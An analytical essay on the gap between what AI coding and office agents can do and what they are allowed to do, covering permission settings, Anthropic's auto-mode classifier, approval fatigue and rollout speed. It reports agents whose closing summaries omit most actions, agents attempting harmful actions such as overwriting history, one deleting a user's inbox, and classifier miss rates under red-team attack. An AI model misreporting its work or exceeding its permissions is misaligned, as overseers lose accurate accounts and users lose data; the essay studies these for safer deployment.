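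SWE-chat also shows that people can hand more work to agents without getting equally safe results. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in those sessions, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all the code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is still a reason not to treat growth in the autonomy agents use as proof that they could reliably do more than they had been allowed to do.

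Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) measures autonomy by who makes the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each prompt set off about ten actions overall, but about 16 when the agent made most of the planning decisions and eight when the user kept control of execution.

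Agents also took more actions for users who knew the subject better. A prompt from a novice typically led to five actions, and one from an expert led to 12. Much of this gap reflects differences in the work. After adjusting for factors including the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each of the four steps from novice to expert, or about 41% more in total. Users who knew the subject also had more success, with at least partial success in 77% of sessions for novices and 91% to 92% for users rated intermediate or above. On the stricter measure, which required hard evidence such as passing tests, the rates were 15% for novices and 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above.

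Claude inferred expertise from the transcript, including from whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well. But if the difference is real, the same permission settings could leave an agent's capability unused with one employee and give it too much freedom with another. The report excludes non-interactive use, where agents run with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity, and these agents may well have the most autonomy.

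### Limits that people set on purpose

Outside coding tools, people seem to give agents less autonomy. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners with 86 systems in production or pilot use and conducted 20 case studies. They report that 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent followed a workflow its developers had set in advance. The only team that let an agent explore freely did so in an isolated test environment.

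These teams restricted their agents mainly to keep them reliable. One agent could investigate faults and write a report for engineers, but could not change the live system. Most teams had little way to tell whether such limits were stricter than the agent's reliability warranted. In three quarters of the case studies, teams had no benchmark set of their own and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in use. Some may have been too cautious and others not cautious enough. The data are from April to November 2025, and the participants came largely from the researchers' professional networks.

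Healthcare AI systems sold as "agentic" operate under near-total human oversight, according to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 developers, implementers and users of healthcare AI in the United States. One interviewee described current systems as "0% autonomous". This is partly because the systems are unreliable. Another interviewee reported asking repeatedly which clinical trials a patient was eligible for and getting four trials on some attempts and none on others.

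Liability also gives clinicians good reason to check an agent's work, even if mistakes become rare, because they remain responsible for the patient whether or not they follow its advice. One assistant for programming brain stimulators cut the clinician's time from 15 minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. If reliability improves while the rules stay the same, the gap between what healthcare agents can do and what they are allowed to do could grow, and changing software settings would not close it.

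Spending data give a broader but cruder view. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) argues that agents working around the clock would spread businesses' AI use more evenly over the week. But in data from the company Ramp, Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card purchases. This suggests that employees still start most of the work. It is weaker evidence that they supervise it, since someone can start an agent on Monday morning and ignore it until the afternoon.

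Surveys can roughly measure what companies intend to allow. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of surveyed companies using autonomous agents let them make certain changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. So large a drop in one month may partly reflect who answered. The question also combines current permission with future plans, so the 56% doesn't measure how much autonomy agents have now.

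### What a deployer should log

A deployer can avoid many of these problems by separately recording what it meant to allow, what the settings permitted and what the agent did. The table uses the earlier example of the developer whose agent was meant to work in one folder but also had the password to the customer database.

| Kind of autonomy | What to record | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | The tasks, files and actions the deployer approves, and where a person must be asked | One folder, with no access to customer data |
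| Effective | The permission mode in force, standing approvals, credentials and network access | The folder and the customer database |
| Exercised | Every tool call, approval, question, interruption and correction, with its time | Edits in the folder, and no use of the password |

The agent has never opened the database, so this deployment would look safe to someone who read only the log of tool calls. They would have to compare the first two rows to see the problem.

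Logs rarely record how much autonomy an agent was authorised to use, so somebody has to write this down before the work begins. Otherwise people tend to decide afterwards that whatever the agent did was acceptable. The written record should include its earlier versions and the name of a person who can change it.

To measure effective permission, the deployer should record the settings that applied during a session, not only those in a configuration file. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains, for example, that Claude Code starts a session in manual mode if the chosen automatic mode is unavailable. Standing approvals can also be broader than they look. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a rule that lets an agent run any Python command essentially lets it run any command. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring autonomy from the code that controls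 an agent, without running the agent. A deployer could use this approach to find excessive permissions before they cause damage, but would still need to check the credentials on the machine where the agent runs.

Measurements of how much autonomy agents use should be based on their tool calls rather than their own summaries. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026) describes a study by Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich of 5,851 developer sessions, in which the agents' closing summaries mentioned only about one action in 11. The summaries also drifted back towards the original plan most strongly when the agent had abandoned it, which is when a reviewer most needs an accurate account.

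Claude Code and Codex already record much of the information needed to measure autonomy. According to Zhu and colleagues, both agents' logs include timestamped user messages, tool calls and results, along with the permission mode. The University of Washington's *SyFI Trace Atlas* uses such logs to measure how long a request takes, from the user's message to the agent's last response, including time spent waiting for tools. A deployer should report that waiting time separately and count the agents that run in parallel.

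The record should include whether a person or a standing rule gave each approval and how long the decision took, since a series of near-instant approvals suggests approval fatigue. It should also include corrections made after the run, which may be the main way people supervise the agent.

None of these entries shows whether the agent could have handled more. For a random sample of jobs, the deployer should therefore also record whether the result was correct and estimate how long a person would have needed. The time estimates allow the deployer to compare the agent's real workload with a time horizon, and the correctness checks show whether longer unsupervised runs are succeeding or just going unexamined.

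## Judging whether unused capability is a danger

An overhang does no harm simply by existing. When Claude Code waits for permission to repair a failing test on a copy of a program, the user loses some time and nothing worse happens. People who consider overhangs dangerous are worried about how they end. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Agents can reliably do more than people let them do.
2. The limits on their use can lift quickly.
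3. Safeguards and institutions adapt to the way people use agents now, so they are unprepared for abilities that nobody is using yet.
4. A sudden release would therefore outrun the safeguards.

The conclusion depends on all the other claims. An overhang that takes 20 years to shrink leaves time to adapt, and a sudden release does little harm if safeguards are already in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and some well-known sceptics each accept parts of this argument, but they seldom combine them.

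### Overhang as a finding and as wasted value

Anthropic argues that agents can do more than people use them for. It calls the difference "significant" but does not call it a danger. It is more concerned about agents spreading into riskier work. It had Claude score tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and found few kinds of action that were high on both. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and Anthropic expects risky, autonomous uses to become more common as agents move into other fields. It recommends that developers monitor agents after deployment, and advises against rules that make a person approve every action, because these would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It gives no advice on how fast users should close the gap between capability and use.

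OpenAI has used "capability overhang" to mean unrealised value. The evidence in its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares users with one another. The models generated seven times as much text while reasoning for power users, at the 95th percentile of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, as for typical users, at the median. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. Even among active users of the business version, 19% had never tried data analysis.

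OpenAI concedes that this is an imperfect proxy, because it doesn't measure the most the tools can do. The ratio could stay the same while the overhang changed a lot. If every subscriber used twice as much reasoning, power users would still use seven times as much as typical ones. If everyone used the reasoning models equally little, the ratio would be one, even though more capability would go unused than now.

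OpenAI warns of the danger that the gap between what AI can do and how people use it will last. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, argued in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that a few countries could pull ahead and leave others behind in ways that are hard to reverse. He recommended faster adoption. The German technology site heise objected, in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, that more use would mainly benefit OpenAI, a point the company's report does not address. Consultants now give businesses similar advice to Osborne's. In *Your AI can do more than your organisation knows how to ask*, Quantium warns executives that every quarter of "under-deployment" puts them further behind.

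Advice like this makes a sudden release somewhat more likely, because a company that fears falling behind has a reason to lift the limits on its agents before it has tested how they behave without them.

### The case for gradual deployment

The idea that society adapts to what it uses is central to the case for gradual deployment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* makes that case for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-level abilities. It argues that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. OpenAI therefore wants to deploy each more powerful system and gain experience of operating it. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* quotes, the company adds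 that people could work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". The low stakes are a large part of the argument, because if a weak system and a powerful one would teach the same lesson, learning it from the weak one risks less harm.

OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* cites cars as a precedent, because they became broadly beneficial only after societies built systems around them, such as seat belts. The example supports the claim that protection follows use, but it is not very comforting, since seat belts became standard decades after cars became common and many people died in the meantime.

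Some safeguards may also have to wait for real use, because tests can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a fault causes harm in one session out of 10,000. A company that tests 300 sessions has a 3% chance of seeing the harm. It would have to test about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance. Few companies will run a test that large, but a popular product can reach that many sessions within hours of its release.

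The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that learning from deployed systems suits OpenAI's commercial strategy. But OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also discusses whether the whole field should slow development as AI approaches the ability to improve itself repeatedly, and suggests that leading labs agree on ways to reduce racing between them. A lab that prefers small steps can't guarantee them if its competitors set the pace.

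Improving models in small steps does not guarantee that their autonomy will grow in small steps. A lab might release a slightly better model every two months while a customer keeps the same approval rule for two years. If the customer then drops the rule, its staff and systems must adjust to two years of improvement all at once. Gradual deployment prevents such a jump only if people also expand their use of the models as each one is released.

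### How much difference speed makes

Suppose people run a million agent sessions a week, a quarter of them without human approval. The vendor then changes the default settings so that every session runs without approval, which adds 750,000 unapproved sessions a week. A fault that people used to catch when they approved actions by hand now harms one in 10,000 of the added sessions, and engineers find and fix it two weeks after the change.

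If the change happens overnight, the fault causes 75 harms a week, or 150 in all. If the vendor spreads the change evenly over 20 weeks, only 75,000 added sessions run in the first two weeks, and the fault causes about eight harms.

More generally, if engineers find the fault *D* weeks after the change begins and the change takes *R* weeks, the gradual path causes *D*/(2*R*) times as much harm as the overnight path, provided *D* is no greater than *R*. Here that is 2/40, or one twentieth. If the engineers took ten weeks to find the fault, it would be a quarter. Going slowly therefore helps most when people find faults early in the rollout.

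This calculation assumes that engineers find the fault on the same date whether the change is overnight or gradual. They may instead find it only after enough people complain. If that takes eight harms, eight occur in both cases, over about 18 hours with the overnight change and about two weeks with the gradual one. The gradual change then gives everyone more time but doesn't reduce the number of harms.

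| When engineers stop the fault | Harms, overnight change | Harms, 20-week change |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the change begins | 150 | 8 |
| Ten weeks after the change begins | 750 | 188 |
| At the eighth harm | 8 | 8 |
| One week after the eighth harm | 83 | 18 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because people need time to respond once they notice a problem. Nearly all the benefit of a slow rollout then comes from reducing the harm that accumulates while they respond. A vendor gains little from a slow rollout if it can switch auto-approval off for everyone within an hour, but a lot if it has to persuade thousands of customers to install an update.

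A slow rollout also means that, over the 20 weeks, people would supervise 7.5 million sessions that could otherwise have run alone. At five minutes each, that would take 625,000 hours. Even with the figures most favourable to the slow rollout, it would prevent about 142 harms, or one for roughly every 4,400 hours of supervision. That much work may be justified if a typical harm is the loss of a customer database, but not if it is a broken test.

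### Whether use can change quickly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that limits on the use of AI can disappear all at once. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. Developers have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step has its own speed limit. Narayanan adds in a set of slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model doesn't tell us whether a product built on it is useful.

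Some of these barriers last for decades. American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, and they say that diffusion through the economy takes decades. Rapid technical progress would not by itself refute this view, because the barriers they describe are outside the technology.

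They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people at once, but most of them may ignore it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users were using them on any given day. But the same essay reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so in that case the barrier was having to pick the model from a menu.

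Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that new AI capabilities, unlike earlier technologies, reach everyone immediately, so people have to decide straight away whether to use them. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to learn, because computers were expensive, connections were slow and there were few websites. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect habits and organisations to change slowly.

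In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra published in Asterisk, Narayanan expanded on one of the barriers. He said that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits the speed. Cotra asked what would happen if AI got better at transferring what it learns in areas where data is easy to collect. An agent might then be able to handle most of a travel company's odd bookings from the start, and this barrier would shrink without the company changing anything. The two Princeton researchers acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves repeated self-improvement.

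Slow diffusion offers much less protection against misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. A criminal who wants an agent to break into computers doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. Biological attacks are harder because the attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and skills that are hard to learn from text.

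*AI is not normal technology*, an online reply, accepts that diffusion is slow and that reliability differs from capability, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. This claim is about the eventual size of the change, so it could be true even if no release were ever sudden.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that unused capability will not suddenly come into use across the whole economy. Their case is weaker for people who have already done the slow work of adoption. Many software developers have connected an agent to their files and tools and learned what to ask of it, so an approval prompt may be the only limit left. A hospital whose agent cannot yet read its patient records still has years of that work ahead.

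### When the limit is the safeguard

Another objection is that the limits may exist for good reason. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues divide agents into five levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), ranging from programs where the model's output has no effect on what happens next to those where the model creates and runs new code. They consider how each level affects values such as accuracy, privacy and security, and conclude that the risks to people grow as users cede more control.

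"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds that some benefits, including assistance and efficiency, grow with autonomy as well as risks, but it sees no clear benefit in full autonomy. It therefore argues that nobody should develop agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, and that agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit. As a warning, it describes a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems.

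Without the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", every coding agent would count as fully autonomous, because agents like Claude Code write and run new code all day. The phrase means that the same agent could be acceptable in a sealed test environment but unacceptable in an account that holds the company's passwords, so in practice the objection is largely about effective permission.

The argument for keeping a person in charge is most convincing for work like missile warning. No agent has shown the success rate that such work requires, so keeping a person in charge leaves no reliable capability unused, and there is no overhang as defined here. The argument is less convincing for test repairs on a copy of the code, where a failure wastes an afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues rank levels of autonomy rather than individual jobs, so their scale doesn't distinguish between the two.

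A limit also protects people only while it stays in place, and lifting it could suddenly release the unused capability. An administrator may be able to remove an approval rule with one click, and a company may keep its rule only until a competitor drops a similar one. Anyone who relies on such a limit should know who can remove it and why they might.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to transform the economy slowly, but their case against relying on laws that restrict access to dangerous models is very close to the overhang argument. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they estimate that restrictions can delay wide access by a few months at most, because downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. If society relied on restrictions and neglected its other defences, one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo the restrictions, and "the damage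 will be that much greater when the dam eventually breaks."

### How much is really unused

The overhang may also be much smaller than it looks, because an agent's time horizon shrinks sharply as the required success rate rises. In early 2026, Anthropic cited METR's time-horizon estimate of five hours, while OpenAI, also citing METR, wrote that the best models could "reliably" complete tasks of more than 30 minutes. OpenAI presumably had a higher success rate in mind. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, whose co-authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability is lagging behind.

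If they are right, an estimate based on accuracy will make the overhang look too large. This weakens the claim that agents can reliably do more than people let them do, but it does not make suddenly loosening the limits any safer. People who believe the inflated estimate may lift their limits anyway and over-delegate. If each of the 750,000 added sessions in the earlier example had a 5% chance of failing, about 37,500 would fail each week. Most of these failures would probably be harmless, but if one in 500 caused harm, that would match the 75 weekly harms in the example.

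The overhang can also change suddenly, even if nobody changes the agent's permissions. Suppose a company requires 95% success before it lets an agent work alone, and its agent manages 93%, so the company rightly withholds permission. If the next model manages 96%, all the work the agent wasn't allowed to do alone becomes overhang on the day the company installs that model.

### The price of closing the gap early

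Starting to use the spare capability now brings the harm forward, though someone who accepts the overhang argument may favor it because it leaves less for a later jump. In the example, a 20-week rollout that starts today causes about eight harms in its first two weeks, whereas leaving the settings alone causes none.

Whether the early start is worthwhile depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the limits would either stay in place or lift overnight a year from now. If the overnight change would still cause 150 harms, starting now leads to fewer expected harms as long as the chance of that change is above 5%. But if engineers learn during the year to find such a fault in two days instead of two weeks, the later change would cause only about 21 harms, and its probability would have to be above 35% for starting now to lead to fewer. If they fix the fault while they wait, it is no longer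 a reason to start early.

Advocates of gradual deployment can reply that engineers improve by dealing with real faults, so a year of waiting would teach them little. This is partly true, as the one-in-10,000 fault shows. But people can prepare for many harms before they arrive, without giving agents more autonomy. Kapoor and Narayanan call for investment in resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. For cyberattacks, they suggest using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying security experts who report weaknesses. For biological attacks, they suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biology products.

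History partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software weaknesses on a scale no person could match. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and they made automated testing a core part of their defence. Internet security as a whole developed less smoothly, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Institutions can prepare for capabilities that nobody is using yet, but they often don't, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little to build resilience so far.

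### Known and unmeasured overhangs

An overhang is much easier to plan for when someone has measured it and deliberately left it in place than when nobody has measured it. Suppose a company's trial shows that its agent repairs tests correctly 95% of the time, and the company still requires approval for each repair. The company knows what to expect if it drops the rule. It can choose when to do so, start with the least important projects, and decide in advance which results would make it stop.

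If a developer hasn't measured an overhang, the ability could come into use whenever someone discovers it. That could be a customer with a clever prompt or an attacker, and the developer may hear about it only afterwards. The developer also can't tell whether lifting a limit would release useful capability or let the agent do work that it does badly. It can't easily decide how much to spend on defences either, because it doesn't know what they have to stop.

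In late 2025, OpenAI took the cautious approach of planning as though each new model could reach the "high" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Defences planned around the August score would have been badly out of date three months later.

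A deployer can apply the same caution to autonomy. When it plans its defences, it should assume that the agent may have an ability nobody has tested, but when it grants permissions, it should assume that the agent lacks that ability until a trial shows otherwise. Testing is usually better than relying on these assumptions, which may lead the deployer to pay for defences it never needs and leave useful work undone.

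Testing an ability does not require releasing it. An online post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, argues that people should share what they learn about these systems and that improvements in agents seem good for safety. One commenter agreed about sharing but disputed the claim about safety. That position is consistent, because a company can test an agent in a sealed environment, tell others what it found and leave every limit in place. But publishing the results may give attackers ideas or attract more investment in agents, so a company may prefer to share some findings only with the people who have to defend against attacks.

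Measurements also go out of date when the model changes. If a company tests its agent in January and installs a new model in March, the test results apply only to the old one. Until the company repeats the test, part of the agent's overhang is unmeasured again.

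## Estimating how fast unused capability could come into use

Better tools, growing trust and competition could each bring an agent's unused capability into use, but at very different speeds. Users may loosen an agent's settings over months as they come to trust it, while a vendor can change the default for most of its customers in a week. Both happened with Claude Code in 2026, and Anthropic published enough figures to compare them.

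### A classifier in place of the human approver

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview. Until then, users tired of approving commands had two main options. They could set up a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools but takes work to maintain, or turn off permission checks altogether, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead.

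Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the agent's actions are reviewed. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, because reading changes nothing and version control can undo a bad edit. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to a classifier, which first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it checks the action again, reasoning step by step.

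The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't see the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

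The second look reduces needless interruptions. On 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full process blocked 0.4%. In a job with 150 such actions, that would mean about 13 needless blocks with the quick check alone and fewer than one with the full process. But the full process also missed more dangerous actions, with a miss rate of 17% on a set of 52, compared with 6.6% for the quick check. The vendor chooses this balance and could change it in an update while a deployer's own settings stayed the same.

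Anthropic extended auto mode to Max subscribers in April, to Pro subscribers in May and to all users on 10 July. On 7 August, it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The feature went from preview to default in 143 days, but customers had only a week's notice of the change in default.

Some sessions did not switch to the new default on the day it was introduced. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users needed a recent version of Claude Code, and the first session after an upgrade usually still began with manual approval. Anyone who had already chosen a different default could keep it, and programs that ran Claude Code without a person at the keyboard kept the old default. A new default therefore takes effect quickly but not instantly, because people update their software at different times.

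### How much autonomy users had already taken

Many users had stopped relying on the prompts well before August. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. These rules were mostly broad. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Apart from such rules, 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

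Users also approved 97% of the prompts they did see, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. If one command in 500 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. In a job with 150 prompts, a 3% refusal rate means four or five refusals, which suggests that users read at least some of the prompts. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were willing to disagree when the question seemed worth their attention. Their settings are better evidence of carelessness, because a user who has approved every Python command in advance won't be prompted about a dangerous one.

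Users had therefore given agents a good deal of autonomy before the default changed. Switching to auto mode tightened control for people who had turned off the checks. It also tightened control for many people with broad rules, because auto mode suspends those rules and sends the commands to the classifier. Control loosened mainly in sessions where someone had been reading the prompts. Anyone who followed only the official defaults would have dated the increase in autonomy to 14 August and missed the autonomy that users had already allowed.

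The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that rate, the remaining half would have taken about a year to write one. A new default could reach most of them within days.

We can't tell from these settings why people loosened them. Auto-approval rises with experience, which suggests trust, but approval fatigue would produce the same pattern. Anthropic reports that fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a business software company, towards turning off the checks entirely. The reason matters for a forecast because trust should fall after a serious failure, and people may then restore the limits. Fatigue grows with every prompt, so adding more prompts after a failure could make it worse.

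### Whether the classifier is safer than the people it replaces

Anthropic, which sells the product, ran or commissioned the published tests of auto mode. The largest was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

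The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding one of these testers as a second check after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

However, the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. An engineer whose company's database is at risk may read prompts more carefully. The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading prompts in long, routine sessions, but much weaker evidence that an expert would do so when approving a change to a live system.

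The 52 dangerous actions Anthropic used in March are closer to real work. They come from sessions in which Claude attempted something harmful, and either an employee refused it or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the classifier's 17% miss rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

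Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples for two weeks, and the classifier's miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Anthropic had never seen some of the examples, so the improvement probably isn't limited to the attacks it had studied. But the examples were deliberately malicious, so the lower miss rate doesn't show how often the classifier still misjudges a user's consent.

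Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often ordinary sessions go wrong.

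The comparison also has a selection problem, because users chose which mode to use. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic customers, including Chad Kunsman of Gusto. Kunsman leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions include more of the work where a mistake can destroy live data. Those sessions could then contain more serious harm even if human approval were just as good as the classifier.

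Still, the results change the previous section's example, which assumed that human approvers would catch a fault that otherwise causes 75 harms a week. The table shows how many of those 75 harms would still happen at the catch rates in Anthropic's tests.

| Who or what reviews the commands | Share caught | Harms per week |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 75 |
| Paid testers, after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | 71 |
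| Paid testers, overall | 13.6% | 65 |
| Classifier, 52 real cases, worst end of the interval | 70% | 23 |
| Classifier, 52 real cases | 83% | 13 |
| Classifier, same commands as the testers | 89% | 8 |
| A careful reviewer (assumed) | 95% | 4 |

If human approvers catch as little in practice as the testers did, removing them adds about ten harms a week instead of 75, and replacing them with the classifier prevents most of the harm. But a team of careful reviewers would lose protection by switching to the classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a regression for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

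The table assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but auto mode may increase it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open at once. If the amount of unsupervised work tripled, the 13 weekly harms would become 38, still fewer than the 65 under inattentive human approval. At the worst end of the interval, however, 23 would become about 68, which is more than 65. With only 52 cases, the estimate is too uncertain to show whether a company that triples its use would end up with more harm or less.

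### From code to email and documents

Anthropic next brought automatic approval to its other products. In September it began merging its chat app with Cowork, its agent for office work. Vonk (2026) reported in *Cowork and chat become one Claude* that manual approval was the default in the merged app. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week.

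Large organisations moved more slowly. In August, Anthropic planned to change Claude Code's default for enterprise and API customers within about a month, but in late September those customers' sessions still began with manual approval. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the default by 28 September, starting with a new version of the software. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* (Ganglani, 2026) reported in November that it was the default on every plan. For the office products, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* states that new enterprise tasks still start with manual approval, except in a side panel of the Chrome browser.

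The test results all come from Claude Code, so they are weaker support for the change in other apps. Programming is a relatively safe place to start because developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, whereas nobody can reliably unsend an email. Two of the customers who praised auto mode don't let it approve messages to other people. Zhou switches to a mode that asks him before Claude posts comments on colleagues' code, and Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

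The effect of a new default also depends on what people have already connected to the agent. Anthropic's *Release notes* record a steady expansion during 2026, with Cowork gaining scheduled tasks in February and the ability to operate a user's computer in March. From July, companies could let Claude send email and change calendar entries through Microsoft 365. Each addition was small, but a change of default can apply to many of them at once. Companies on Team and Enterprise plans have some protection because tools that can make changes in connected services need approval for each task unless the organisation allows otherwise.

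Merging the apps removes another obstacle, because people no longer have to decide to use an agent. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026) describes a version in which every conversation begins as a chat. If a request needs code or files, Claude keeps working in the cloud, even after the user closes the laptop. Someone who has never looked for an agent may therefore start using one by asking for a spreadsheet. Use of ChatGPT's reasoning models spread in a similar way once GPT-5 began choosing them automatically.

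### Agents from outside the vendor

A vendor's default settings don't apply to people who run its models in other software. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread in early 2026, lets people connect a model to their own files, messages and accounts. Its users didn't have to wait for a large AI company to relax its approval rules. Some gave it a great deal of access, and it deleted the email inbox of one of them.

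OpenClaw increased computing demand enough that Anthropic changed its prices. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, thezvi quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, announcing with a day's notice that Claude subscriptions would stop covering third-party tools like OpenClaw. Cherny explained that Anthropic hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way these tools use its models. People could still run the tools with Claude if they paid separately.

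This is evidence of heavy use, but not necessarily of wide adoption, because one agent that runs all day can consume as much computing power as many people who only chat. Download counts could overstate lasting use, since plenty of people try a new tool once and abandon it. A count of agents still active a month after installation would better measure how much unused capability OpenClaw had brought into use.

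The episode also shows that price can slow the use of spare capability when no permission setting does. A subscriber who pays a flat fee has little reason to stop an agent from running overnight, but someone who pays for each use has a reason to. A sharp fall in the price of running models could therefore increase autonomy even if every approval rule stayed the same.

### Evidence of competitive pressure

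Competition can speed up a release if autonomy gives companies an advantage that their rivals can see. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. A software company might well copy a rival that had gained 25%. But these users chose auto mode, and they may already have been the busier developers. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of useful work, because some are trivial and reviewers reject others.

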